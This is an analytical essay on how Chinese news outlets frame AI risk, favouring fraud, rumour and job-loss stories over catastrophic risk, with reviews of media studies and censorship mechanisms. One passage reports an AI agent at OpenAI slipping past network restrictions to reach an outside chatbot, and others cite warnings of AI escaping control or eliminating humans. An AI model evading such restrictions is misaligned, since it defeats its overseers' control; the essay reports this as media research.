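# Why Chinese media report AI fraud, rumours and job loss more than catastrophic AI risk

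## Two kinds of AI risk story and how Chinese news is made

News reports in mainland China about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deal mostly with fraud, false rumours and lost jobs. Warnings that advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale or permanently escape human control reach Chinese readers less often. The news may be a misleading guide to what people in China think about AI, because editors work under party supervision, the police supply much of their crime news, and some of the people in China who worry most about AI speak mainly to other specialists.

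A fraud from the spring of 2023 is an example of the common kind of story. Police in Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, announced that a man surnamed Guo, who ran a technology company in Fuzhou, had transferred 4.3 million yuan (about $610,000) after a fraudster used AI to imitate his friend's face and voice on a video call. Guo thought his friend needed a deposit for a bidding process, according to the police statement in BusinessLIVE's *‘Deepfake’ scam uncovered in China* (2023). China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023) reported that the police had blocked 3.37 million yuan with the bank's help and were still trying to recover the other 931,600.

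The rarer kind of story appeared in July 2026. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct. The news site Guancha (观察者网) used that remark as the headline of a short report, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Zeng argued that people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe. He therefore said people should never let AI decide for them, and that if they give up that responsibility, the moment when they lose control has come.

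The two stories differ in scale, and also in the cause, culprit and remedy they suggest. In Guo's case, an unnamed fraudster used a convincing imitation, and the remedies were within reach: a warier public, quick police and a bank that freezes the transfer. Zeng traced the danger to the nature of the technology and to the human habit of leaving decisions to it. That warning had no specific culprit, and the police cannot supply its remedy, effective control over every AI system. Researchers call it framing when a journalist or a source selects some aspects of an issue and so suggests a cause, a culprit and a remedy. A frame need not be false. The Baotou police described a real crime, but a reporter could have told it as a story about the companies that make face-swapping software.

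The speaker's identity also doesn't determine which kind of risk story gets written. In 2023, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of mass death and human extinction. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) treats that paper as a sign of growing concern among China's scientific elite. In 2026, the magazine China Newsweek covered a talk by Yao under the headline *知名院士，发出警醒* ("Famous academician sounds a warning") (王, 2026). The warning was that AI will keep raising the standard for publishable research, so scientists and students should learn to work in teams with it. Yao may have raised no other danger in the talk. But a count based on headlines would include the article as a risk story, even though its content is closer to career advice.

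Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues the public thinks important. It concerns how much attention an issue gets, whereas framing concerns how people present it. The Baotou police put out their statement on a Saturday. By Monday, avoiding AI scams was a heated topic on the social media platform Weibo, according to Global Times' *Chinese netizens stay alert over AI scam* (2023). Business and technology outlets followed, and all of this coverage drew on the one police statement. Yicai Global's *China Uncovers Country's Largest AI Face Swap Scam for Nearly USD610,000* (2023) led with the sum, a national record for this kind of theft. TechNode's *Face swapping fraud sparks AI powered crime fears in China* (2023) discussed the case alongside draft rules on generative AI that the internet regulator had published in April. The episode is weaker evidence of agenda-setting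 than it looks. It shows that people on Weibo noticed the case, but only surveys could establish whether they came to rank fraud above other dangers of AI.

Harm-focused framing presents AI risk as present, identifiable injury to particular people, such as fraud, false rumours or lost jobs. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (shikong), can describe either kind of risk. 科技日报's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026), a Science and Technology Daily article that asks whether AI development should slow down, uses the word for things that had already happened. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision) at the American company OpenAI had slipped past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI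 had stopped training its newest models. 联合早报's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an explainer in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, follows the International AI Safety Report 2026 in using a much stricter definition, under which full loss of control means that people could regain command of a system only with extreme difficulty, or never. The looser meaning, AI systems acting outside effective human oversight, is more useful for reading Chinese news, although most such incidents are nowhere near a catastrophe.

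### Who owns the outlets, who pays and who can punish

Central party media are the outlets closest to the leadership. They include People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee; Xinhua, the state news agency; China Central Television; and national papers backed by a ministry, such as Science and Technology Daily. The party and the state own these outlets, which get their money from public budgets, subscriptions that party and government offices take out more or less as a duty, and some advertising. The Central Propaganda Department supervises them and has a say in who edits them, so it enforces discipline largely through its influence over careers.

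Local and metropolitan papers also belong to the party and the state, one or two levels down. The Yangtse Evening Post in Nanjing is part of the newspaper group of the Jiangsu provincial party committee. But it also sells print advertising, online advertising and technical services, and papers that depend on this income need stories that ordinary people want to read. One such story is *在德国留学生被假警察“云监控”13天索要758万元，用AI 视频换脸冒充真警察是新套路* (2026), an investigation by the paper's Ziniu News (紫牛新闻). Fake Shanghai policemen kept a music student in Berlin and his girlfriend on camera for 13 days, then demanded 7.58 million yuan as bail. The couple paid nothing and never went to the Chinese police, so the story did not come from a police press release. Even so, the reporter turned to a Shanghai anti-fraud officer to explain the scam, and he confirmed that the swindlers had impersonated one of his real colleagues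 with an AI face swap. If such a paper oversteps, the provincial or city propaganda department can reprimand or replace its editors, and press regulators can withdraw its licence or a reporter's press card.

Commercial technology and finance media are harder to classify. Tencent and Sina, which run large news portals and apps, have private shareholders and earn money from advertising and other online business. Smaller technology sites also depend on advertising. The finance outlet Yicai, however, is part of the state-owned Shanghai Media Group. Private companies may not gather political news online, so the portals mostly republish what licensed organisations have written. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, issues the licences and can summon managers, impose fines or suspend a news channel.

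Foreign technology news passes through this part of the system fairly easily. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 retold an article from the American magazine Fortune in *“AI 教父”辛顿警告：AI 执行看似无害的任务，仍有“毁灭人类”的风险*. Hinton warned that an AI given a harmless task, such as reducing carbon dioxide in the air, might conclude that the most effective method was to eliminate people. He wanted governments to have independent evaluators test the models.

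Self-media (自媒体, zimeiti) are accounts that individuals or small companies run on WeChat, Weibo, Douyin and similar platforms, outside licensed news organisations. The account holders own them, though a platform can close an account. They earn money from advertising, sponsored posts, readers' tips or whatever business the account promotes. *当“孙子”的脸可以伪造* (2026), a column on Sina's finance site by the Beijing lawyer Meng Bo, answers ten legal questions about face-swap fraud. Meng would presumably welcome clients from among its readers. The column opens by reporting that by September 2026 the police had solved more than 300 face-swap fraud cases, worth over 500 million yuan. Meng took these figures from media reports that quoted the Ministry of Public Security. Self-media have the least protection of any type of outlet. The platform can delete a post, the CAC can order it to do so, and the police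 can detain the author for spreading rumours.

Stories often cross these boundaries. Zeng's warning reached Sina's readers through an account called 热点聚焦 (roughly "Hot Topics in Focus"), which had copied it from 观察者网. Anyone measuring Chinese coverage has to decide whether to count that as one article or two, and which kind of outlet it belongs to.

### Control, and the criticism that the party permits

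Propaganda directives are instructions from the party's propaganda departments or the CAC to editors and platforms. An editor may learn that a subject is off limits, that only Xinhua's version may run, or that a story must stay off the home page. In the years after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the party adopted the doctrine behind these directives, "public opinion guidance", the conviction that it must control news and debate to keep the regime stable, as the media newsletter Lingua Sinica recounts in *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026). In 2013 an internal party directive called Document 9 rejected public-interest journalism as a Western idea, and later that year the party began calling on media to spread "positive energy".

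Editors often soften or drop stories without any directive, because they seldom know exactly what is allowed and are punished if they get it wrong. This self-censorship leaves little trace in print, so researchers have to ask journalists about it. Platforms do something similar on a larger scale. They answer to the CAC for what their users post, so they filter keywords, employ reviewers, limit how far posts spread and manage trending lists.

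Privately owned platforms still have ties to the party. In March 2026 the CAC co-organised a media forum in Henan on using AI to produce "positive energy". Lingua Sinica reported that Weibo's executive editor-in-chief joined representatives of People's Daily's new media department and a state-run Beijing Daily account in a session on how official and corporate messages can go viral. In the newsletter's account, speakers praised what AI could do for media production and voiced no concern about it.

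This doesn't show that editors have been told to avoid writing about human extinction. Guancha put the word "extinction" in a headline and Sina carried it, which would be unlikely under a blanket ban.

The party also wants some criticism. Under "supervision by public opinion" (舆论监督, yulun jiandu), Chinese media are officially allowed to expose wrongdoing within limits the party sets, and businesses are among the usual targets. Sixth Tone's commentary *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* is based on 23 influential investigations of AI that appeared on WeChat between 2019 and 2023. In a well-known one, People Magazine described food delivery riders who risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithmic system, and two large companies then promised to adjust their apps. The researchers found that such investigations are more likely to lead to change when they agree with what regulators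 already want, and that Chinese media seldom follow regulation closely before officials have decided. The collection shows that Chinese reporters do criticise AI, and that they placed much of the blame on the companies behind the algorithms. It doesn't show how common such criticism is, because the researchers picked the reports for their influence.

### One word for safety and security

Anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so "AI anquan" can refer to the control of online content, to cybersecurity or to the prevention of catastrophe. For years, party leaders have used the phrase 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, which can be translated as "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". English readers of that version picture engineers keeping a powerful machine from doing harm. If the translator writes "secure" instead of "safe", the phrase is about protecting the nation, and "controllable"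 means controlled by China rather than by human operators. Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged from the context that the leaders had long meant something like the second version.

The meaning of anquan is also ambiguous in regulation. The CAC's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out anquan evaluations. Sheehan explains that their purpose was to keep politically sensitive content from spreading and to protect citizens' economic and social rights, though an outsider might take them for tests of dangerous capabilities. The word is also in the Chinese title of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a risk document published under CAC guidance in 2024. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning open. Counting articles that contain anquan would group censorship rules and antivirus advice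 with warnings about extinction.

### The explanations on offer

Chinese editors may favour stories about fraud, rumours and lost jobs because criminals and companies are safe to blame, while a story about catastrophe could lead to questions about the state's own plans. Another possible explanation is that police and regulators, who want the public alert but calm, hand out stories about fraud and rumour, and newsrooms print them. A third is developmentalism, the belief that economic and technological growth is the nation's first task and the remedy for most of its problems, which makes it awkward to describe AI itself as a threat. Others would explain the pattern by news value alone, since a fraud story has a victim, a sum of money and an officer willing to talk, and it sells. The opposing view is that the imbalance is partly an illusion, because Chinese officials and scientists do discuss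 loss of control, but in policy documents and at specialist meetings that most readers never see.

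## How much of each kind of story Chinese media carry

All of these explanations assume a large imbalance, but nobody appears to have published a count of both kinds of risk story across Chinese media. The belief that stories about fraud, rumours and job losses far outnumber those about catastrophe comes from people who follow Chinese news closely and from a handful of studies of related subjects, such as the tone of AI coverage in general, arguments about AI ethics, or the Chinese reception of a few Western essays. The belief is probably right, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate, and whether it is wider in China than elsewhere is even harder to judge. If newspapers in other countries also write far more about jobs and scams than about extinction, much of the pattern doesn't need an explanation specific to China.

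### Before ChatGPT

The largest and oldest count is in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020), which analysed 140,000 articles about AI published from 2015 to 2018. Some came from People's Daily Online and the others from WeChat, a messaging app on which companies, news outlets and private individuals also publish articles. WeChat writers mostly didn't challenge the official view of AI, contrary to the researchers' expectations. On both platforms, companies and government bodies dominated the discussion, which was mainly about AI's economic potential and strongly positive, with little critical debate. Using a topic model, a program that sorts articles into themes by the words they share, the researchers found no prevalent theme on People's Daily Online that framed AI as a social or ethical issue.

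In those years, stories about catastrophe competed for space mainly with good news about AI. Stories about any danger from AI were a small part of the total, so a low number of extinction stories would have meant very little. The data also stop almost four years before the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the present boom, and well before the wave of face-swap frauds. They are out of date, but they show where Chinese coverage started.

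Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, looked for critical debate where they were most likely to find it. They searched WeChat and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and students, for the phrases "AI ethics" and "AI morality" in posts up to the end of 2020. They found 1,173 posts on WeChat and kept 395 after removing duplicates, promotions and purely factual news reports. From Zhihu they kept 124 questions with three answers each, or 372 posts. They noted up to three hopes or concerns in each post.

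| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible when AI fails | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| "Concerns for humanity" | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Employment | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Opaque "black box" systems | 5.6% | 2.3% |

(The paper is not consistent about whether these are percentages of posts or of concerns, so the order matters more than the decimals.)

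On WeChat, concerns about humanity ranked above concerns about jobs. This is some evidence that Chinese writers discuss catastrophic risk, but the category is broad. It includes fears that machines will surpass people and threaten the human race, as well as fears that AI will leave people isolated or take the human touch out of nursing and teaching. Only the first kind of fear concerns catastrophe, and Zhihu posts about it mostly date from before 2018 and often draw on science fiction.

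The sample also leans heavily towards researchers in AI ethics and governance, who wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles. One of the most prolific was Zeng Yi, whose warning about extinction Guancha put in a headline in 2026. Government-affiliated organisations and party-state media together wrote 6.1%. Mao and Shi-Kupfer excluded factual news, which rules out items like the one the Baotou police produced in 2023. That was sensible for a study of opinion, but it means the table doesn't show what the news covered. The examples of biased AI on WeChat do bear on who gets the blame. Most came from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software, and the Chinese ones concerned commercial platforms that charge different customers different prices.

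### Weibo since 2023

More recent work has concentrated on social media. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) examined 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025, between China's first rules on generative AI and the launch of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Institutional accounts mostly promoted compliance with the rules. Ordinary users complained, often with satire or anger, about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of a creative work.

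In Zhang's study, posts with "existential or justice-oriented concerns" received up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with policy. This is weak evidence that the Chinese public wants more warnings about extinction than the media provide. The category combines existential worries with complaints about injustice, and a post about a stolen drawing presumably belongs to the second group. Zhang also reports that Gold V accounts, which on Weibo are verified individuals with large audiences, averaged 117.95 likes per post, which is also 7.3 times the average of 16.09 for Blue V accounts, which are verified organisations. That could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the difference in engagement may have more to do with who was posting than with what they were worried about.

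A subject can attract many likes per post and still come up rarely, so engagement doesn't measure how often the media cover it. The #AICheating campaign, which Zhang singles out as a success, was about academic integrity and gathered 2.3 billion views.

Other studies cover only one side of the comparison. *AI冲击何以引发职业焦虑?* ("Why does the impact of AI cause anxiety about jobs?") covers Weibo posts about AI and unemployment from the end of November 2022 to the end of 2024. The posts were mostly negative, with fears ranging from personal inadequacy to the replacement of whole occupations and mass unemployment. This is good evidence that people on Weibo worry about work, but it can't show that they worry about work more than about anything else, because the researchers collected only posts about work.

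Deng and Ahmed (2025) look more directly at journalism in *Perceptions and paradigms*, a study of trending news reports on social media. They identified seven ways of framing AI, from optimistic to pessimistic, and found that scientists, managers, policymakers and people affected by AI interpret it differently when reporters quote them. But the study is qualitative and doesn't show how many articles use each frame, in China or elsewhere.

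### What Chinese readers get of Western warnings

The best recent evidence on the catastrophic side starts from the warnings themselves. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed any of four Western essays. Duff is a British diplomat who did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The essays all predict superintelligent AI within a few years:

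- "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for an American Manhattan Project to keep the lead in AI.
- "Superintelligence Strategy", in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter each other from building such a system.
- "AI 2027", a scenario of a race between the United States and China by Daniel Kokotajlo and others.
- "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the main risks of powerful AI by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic.

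The last two were each covered in more than 20 articles, "Situational Awareness" in 13 and "Superintelligence Strategy" in only six. Some of the coverage had little to do with danger. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year after it came out because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money.

Duff describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic overall. In 85% of the sources, the writers took no position on what Amodei's essay said. A WeChat account called AI Era (新智元) published a summary the day after the essay appeared, using the image of a sword of Damocles. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff. Neutrality can also be a form of caution, because summarising an American's warning lets a writer publish it without having to endorse it.

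Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each had over a million readers in total, and that the other two had hundreds of thousands. Zhihu threads were especially popular, with nearly 280,000 views for those on Amodei and nearly 200,000 for those on "AI 2027". These are respectable numbers for long essays about superintelligence, but WeChat alone had more than 1.2 billion monthly users in China in 2020. Hashtag views and article views are different measures, but the gap between these figures and the 2.3 billion views for #AICheating is too large for that difference to explain.

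Technology accounts and finance outlets, including Sina Finance, covered all four essays at length. The only state-linked coverage came from The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site in Shanghai, which picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank, which discussed a third. People who follow AI for work or as investors could easily have read about loss of control, while readers of People's Daily may well have missed these essays.

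The writers often left out the rivalry between the United States and China, which is central to all four essays. Only 43% of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The figure was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news provider, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the party. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". AI Era printed a shortened timeline of "AI 2027" with all discussion of China removed.

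Duff thinks these were mostly decisions by individual writers and editors. The originals are freely accessible in mainland China, and some of the sources discuss China openly, which one wouldn't expect under a general order. He adds that readers may find the technology more interesting than the geopolitics. Wall Street News removed one paragraph about the party from a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI and kept the rest, which suggests that catastrophe was not the forbidden subject.

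This is evidence that Chinese media report the warnings, but it doesn't show what share of the news they make up. Duff searched for articles about the essays, so he could have found 61 whether Chinese outlets published 6,000 other articles on AI in the same period or six million. His collection probably also misses articles that platforms deleted before he looked.

Chinese coverage of catastrophic AI risk typically seems to have foreign origins. Gittings (2025) writes in *Existential Risk* that Chinese writers use the usual term for existential risk, 生存风险 (shengcun fengxian), infrequently and mostly when they translate or summarise foreign research. Gittings, a former East Asia editor of the Guardian who is now at the SOAS China Institute in London, mentions a long review of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in the Economic Observer in 2022, and regular reports on the Doomsday Clock, the annual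 American estimate of how close the world is to disaster. He was writing about existential risk of every kind, including nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and his claim is an informed observation rather than a count.

He did look for home-grown material. In 2023 China's State Council, the central government, published a document whose preface asked whether human civilisation could survive the crises facing it. He found that later commentaries on the document rarely took up that language and wrote about multipolarity, hegemony and the Belt and Road instead. The media can therefore mostly pass over a very bleak sentence in an official text, even though no censor could object to their quoting it.

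Counting only articles that use the term 生存风险 ("existential risk") can understate how much Chinese media cover the subject. Guancha's headline about Zeng Yi used 灭绝 ("extinction"), and IT之家's headline about Geoffrey Hinton used a phrase meaning "destroying humanity". A search for 生存风险 would find neither headline, and a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that Chinese news sites ignore the subject.

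### The same imbalance in English

News coverage of AI in other countries has actually been counted, and the results make the Chinese pattern look less unusual. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model, GPT-4o, to identify the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

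Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles, with 6.7% in North America and 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East. Economic risks, which include jobs, appeared in 25.3%, and deception and manipulation, which include political trickery as well as fraud, appeared in 18.5%. So English-language outlets also covered economic risks about 3.5 times as often as existential risks, and deception and manipulation about 2.6 times as often.

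Even 7.24% is generous. It is a share of the articles that reported something bad about AI. As a share of all 42,853 articles, it comes to a little under 3%. The model also put too much into the existential category. When the researchers compared its work with their own coding of 1,060 sample statements, it had caught 95% of the existential ones, but a quarter of what it labelled existential belonged elsewhere. (The instructions they printed for the model define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because somebody pasted in the wrong line. The model seems to have gone by the name of the category.)

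Chinese outlets contributed only 549 articles, or 1.3% of the sample, and the whole sample was in English. English-language outlets in China write largely for foreigners, so these articles are little evidence of what domestic readers see. Allaham and colleagues also give no separate result for China. Their figures are useful for comparison with Chinese coverage but don't measure it.

There is no single Western pattern to compare China with, either. A second study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), applied a different list of risks to news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Social, economic and environmental risks led overall, though by less in India and Israel. Within the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about that group of risks, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious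 actors and misuse, the category that includes scams. News outlets can evidently focus on this category without a propaganda department directing them.

Counts also depend on when the articles were published. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the language of AI coverage before and after the chatbot's release and found that later coverage was more concerned with risk, with a much larger share of sentences conveying a warning. Differences between Chinese articles from 2018 and American ones from 2024 would therefore be partly due to their dates.

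This does not rule out a contrast. Chinese-language news may carry far less than 3%, or the two systems may have similar proportions for different reasons. But the Chinese share is unusual only if it falls below this benchmark, and the present evidence does not show whether it does.

### More common, suppressed or displaced

People who say that fraud stories "crowd out" catastrophe in China may mean that harm stories are more common, that someone suppresses stories about catastrophe, or that harm stories displace them, so that with fewer reports of fraud there would be more about extinction. Only the third is crowding out in the strict sense, because only there are harm stories said to cause the shortage of stories about catastrophe. The three meanings are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is quite different.

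Suppose that Chinese outlets publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, 20 of them about catastrophe, and some years later publish 6,000, of which 60 are about catastrophe. The number of articles about catastrophe has tripled, but their share of AI coverage has halved, from 2% to 1%. Two researchers with correct figures could therefore report opposite trends, one that the subject is fading from Chinese coverage and the other that it is booming. If the outlets publish 100,000 articles on all subjects in each of the two years, catastrophic AI risk has also grown as a share of all news, from 0.02% to 0.06%.

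Counts of published articles can't show whether the other 5,940 articles displaced coverage of catastrophic risk, because that depends on what editors would have published otherwise. If editors had 100 catastrophe articles ready and dropped 40 to make room for police bulletins about face-swapping, the bulletins displaced those 40, even though the number published still tripled. If editors would have run the same 60 whatever the police sent them, nothing was displaced, even though the share halved. The frauds might even have increased catastrophe coverage. A run of them might persuade editors that articles about the dangers of AI attract readers, so that they commission pieces on extinction as well, and without the frauds there would have been only 30.

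For one kind of story to displace another, the two must also compete for something scarce. A printed newspaper has limited space on its front page and a limited number of reporters. A WeChat account can easily publish another article, so stories there would have to compete for readers' attention or a place on a trending list. Experiments on whether one risk drives out concern about another come later.

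Proving suppression would take a leaked directive, a record of deleted posts, or editors who describe what they held back. A low share of articles isn't enough, since editors may simply find the subject dull. The evidence so far suggests there is no general ban, and Duff's 61 sources are stronger evidence of that than Guancha's single headline. A milder restriction is still quite possible, such as an unspoken understanding at party newspapers that this is not their subject. State media's near silence on the four essays fits that explanation, but it fits lack of interest just as well.

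The first claim, that harm stories are more common, is likely true, though no one has counted the stories. The second claim is doubtful in its strong form. There is hardly any direct evidence from Chinese newsrooms for or against the third.

### What a proper count would need

A good count is feasible with tools that already exist for Chinese text. *Risk Characteristics and Semantic Imagery of Generative AI* (Kuang and Liu, 2024), for example, uses topic models and maps of which words occur together to study how Chinese online communities discuss the risks of generative AI. But there is no sample of news from before ChatGPT to the present that covers central party media, local papers, commercial outlets and self-media separately, and that uses one set of definitions for stories about fraud, rumours and job loss and stories about catastrophic risk.

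Collecting the data would be laborious. Mao and Shi-Kupfer had to reach WeChat through an outside search engine, Sogou, and could not tell how its ranking had shaped their results. The English-language studies also lost articles. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had identified, because the others had vanished or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. In China the vanished articles may be the most interesting, so researchers would have to save pages on the day of publication and check later which had disappeared. Because other sites copy some articles, such as Guancha's report on Zeng Yi, a careful study would give totals with and without the copies.

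Somebody then has to read the articles, because search words such as anquan and 失控 are too ambiguous and headlines can mislead, as the one about Andrew Yao did. Articles that mention "AI risks" without specifying any need their own category. This vagueness became more common in coverage after ChatGPT.

Stories about catastrophic risk are harder to measure because they are rare. If catastrophe appears in 2% of AI articles, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20, and the true share could then lie anywhere between roughly 1% and 3%. That range is too wide to compare China with another country, let alone People's Daily with a technology site. Researchers would need software to sort a larger sample, and its mistakes would distort the count. If a program catches 19 of those 20 articles but wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, it will produce about 20 false alarms, so about half the articles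 it flags will be about something else. Human readers would have to check every flagged article and many of the unflagged ones.

The coders who classify the Chinese stories should also apply the same definitions to Japanese, Indian or American news from the same months. Without that comparison, even a perfect count of Chinese stories would show only that catastrophe is a minority theme in China, as it is in the English-language press.

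## The explanation from political safety: criminals and companies can be blamed

A story about danger usually needs a culprit, and in China some culprits are much safer to name than others. Editors can condemn swindlers. They can also criticise platform companies, though the police punish people who spread false claims about businesses, as in the 14 cases reported in Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). A story about AI that nobody can control is more awkward, because if the danger lies in the technology itself, readers may question the party leadership's decision that the country should have so much of it.

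The leadership has tied itself closely to AI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 Xi Jinping urged officials to mobilise national resources to spread AI through the economy (Wang 2026, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*). The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% penetration across society by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (Stephen G., *China on AI Job Loss*). A newspaper that called AI uncontrollable would cast doubt on these plans. According to the explanation from political safety, editors therefore avoid the subject without being ordered to, because a warning about extinction might get them into trouble, while a report on face-swap fraud is safe to print.

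This argument has a gap, because the culprit in a story about catastrophe doesn't have to be Chinese. American companies build many of the most powerful models, and Chinese editors can blame them without political risk, as Science and Technology Daily could when it reported on OpenAI's runaway agent. The explanation is therefore strongest for stories about what a Chinese laboratory might build or what the party's own plans might lead to.

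### What Chinese investigations criticise

The best evidence on whom Chinese journalists blame is *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (Ji, Kuai and Zamith, 2024), the academic study behind the Sixth Tone commentary on 23 investigations of AI. Ji, Kuai and Zamith searched WeChat for "algorithm" and "AI" and got more than 45,000 results, ranked by relevance, date and popularity. They found 11 journalistic investigations in the first 30 pages, and 12 more through the accounts that had published those. They excluded press releases, official statements, translations and news reports that involved no investigation. The 23 articles date from January 2019 to May 2023, and about half came from outlets that were already well known before the digital era.

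The journalists made three main criticisms. They objected to mechanical logic in parts of life where people don't want it, such as romance. One article described graduates of elite universities who used algorithms to "calculate" each other as partners. The journalists also complained that apps reduce people to data and feed that data into systems outsiders can't inspect. Finally, they argued that algorithms take away people's control over their own lives, especially at work.

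The journalists sometimes used surprisingly dark language about dating apps and delivery schedules. They wrote that algorithms were "invading" people's lives, "taking control" of their work and even "ruling" over whole domains. The same words could describe machines escaping human control, but the journalists held private companies responsible.

A reporter for Half Moon Talk, a Xinhua magazine, ordered the same taxi rides on several phones. In five of 12 tests, the ride-hailing company Didi quoted iPhone users a higher price than Android users, although the difference was often within half a yuan. This was the only clear attempt in the sample to test an algorithm. The article also quoted an official of Shanghai's consumer protection committee, who called such pricing an abuse of power by the platforms.

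Government bodies use AI too, but the investigations barely covered this. When officials did appear, it was mostly as protectors. One article about addictive apps presented the national rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 as a significant step, and reported that popular apps had added a button to switch off personalised content in response. The journalists didn't ask how officials had drawn up such policies or whether the policies might do harm. Ji and colleagues conclude that the same reporters acted as watchdogs over companies and as "loyal facilitators" for the state. They connect this with an instruction in the 2017 plan to publicise AI's progress so that the whole of society would support its development.

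This is good evidence for the part of the explanation that concerns companies, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Although none of the 23 headlines is about extinction, the researchers chose articles that ranked high in a search or that those accounts had published, and the sample ends only six months after the release of ChatGPT. They also excluded translations, which are one of the main ways extinction warnings reach Chinese readers. They list the absence of state media as a further limitation, but the sample includes Half Moon Talk, a Xinhua magazine. Its inclusion supports the explanation, if anything, because it shows that even a state magazine can accuse a large technology company of cheating its customers.

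A lack of skills and money could also account for some of the pattern, though a shortage of skills can't explain why reporters examined facial recognition in hotels and largely left the government's use of it alone. In Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Journalists, An Uphill Battle to Scrutinize AI*, Kuai points out that most of the reporters had a background in social or business news, that newsrooms can't afford people with technical training, and that companies seldom let their engineers talk. Reporters like these would naturally write about workers and consumers rather than the behaviour of advanced models. They did cover facial recognition at hotel check-ins, and according to Sixth Tone, pressure from Chinese media helped to curb it. Facial recognition in a police station is a social story as well, and covering it takes no more technical knowledge.

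### The delivery riders

The best known of the 23 investigations is "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", which People Magazine published in September 2020 after six months of research. The left-wing collective Chuang (2020) translated it into English and reported that it had 3.16 million views through the original link on Weibo.

The magazine set out to explain why so many riders were having accidents. A former station manager at Meituan, one of the two dominant delivery companies, recalled that in 2016 riders had at most an hour to carry a meal three kilometres. Meituan cut the limit to 45 minutes in 2017 and to 38 in 2018. Riders who were late risked bad reviews, lower pay and dismissal, so they ran red lights and drove against the traffic. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thought the shrinking time limits were the main cause of the accidents. Meituan's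 safety checks could make things worse. The app required riders, at random times, to stop within five minutes and photograph themselves in helmet and uniform, and those who failed faced a fine of 300 to 1,000 yuan or suspension.

The article could easily have blamed local government too. In Shanghai's Pudong district, the traffic police made riders wear electronic vests and deducted points for each offence, and a rider who lost 36 points could lose the job. The article reports that these measures had little effect, but it portrays the officers sympathetically. Some of them finish the deliveries of riders they have stopped, and then ask the customer for a five-star rating. A traffic officer in Shenzhen blamed the fierce competition between the platforms, though he added that many cities don't have enough lanes for scooters. Readers can find criticism of the authorities in the article, but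 it puts most of the blame on the companies and their algorithms.

The companies reacted within days. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility, while its rival Ele.me let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Many people thought Ele.me was passing the responsibility on to its customers. On 10 November, the government released new antitrust guidelines aimed at big technology companies, and the CAC told the companies not to turn consumers into "prisoners to algorithms", a phrase that Chuang considered an echo of the article. The magazine may have influenced the regulators, or they may already have been turning against the platforms when it published the article. Either way, the magazine was attacking companies that the state was happy to see attacked.

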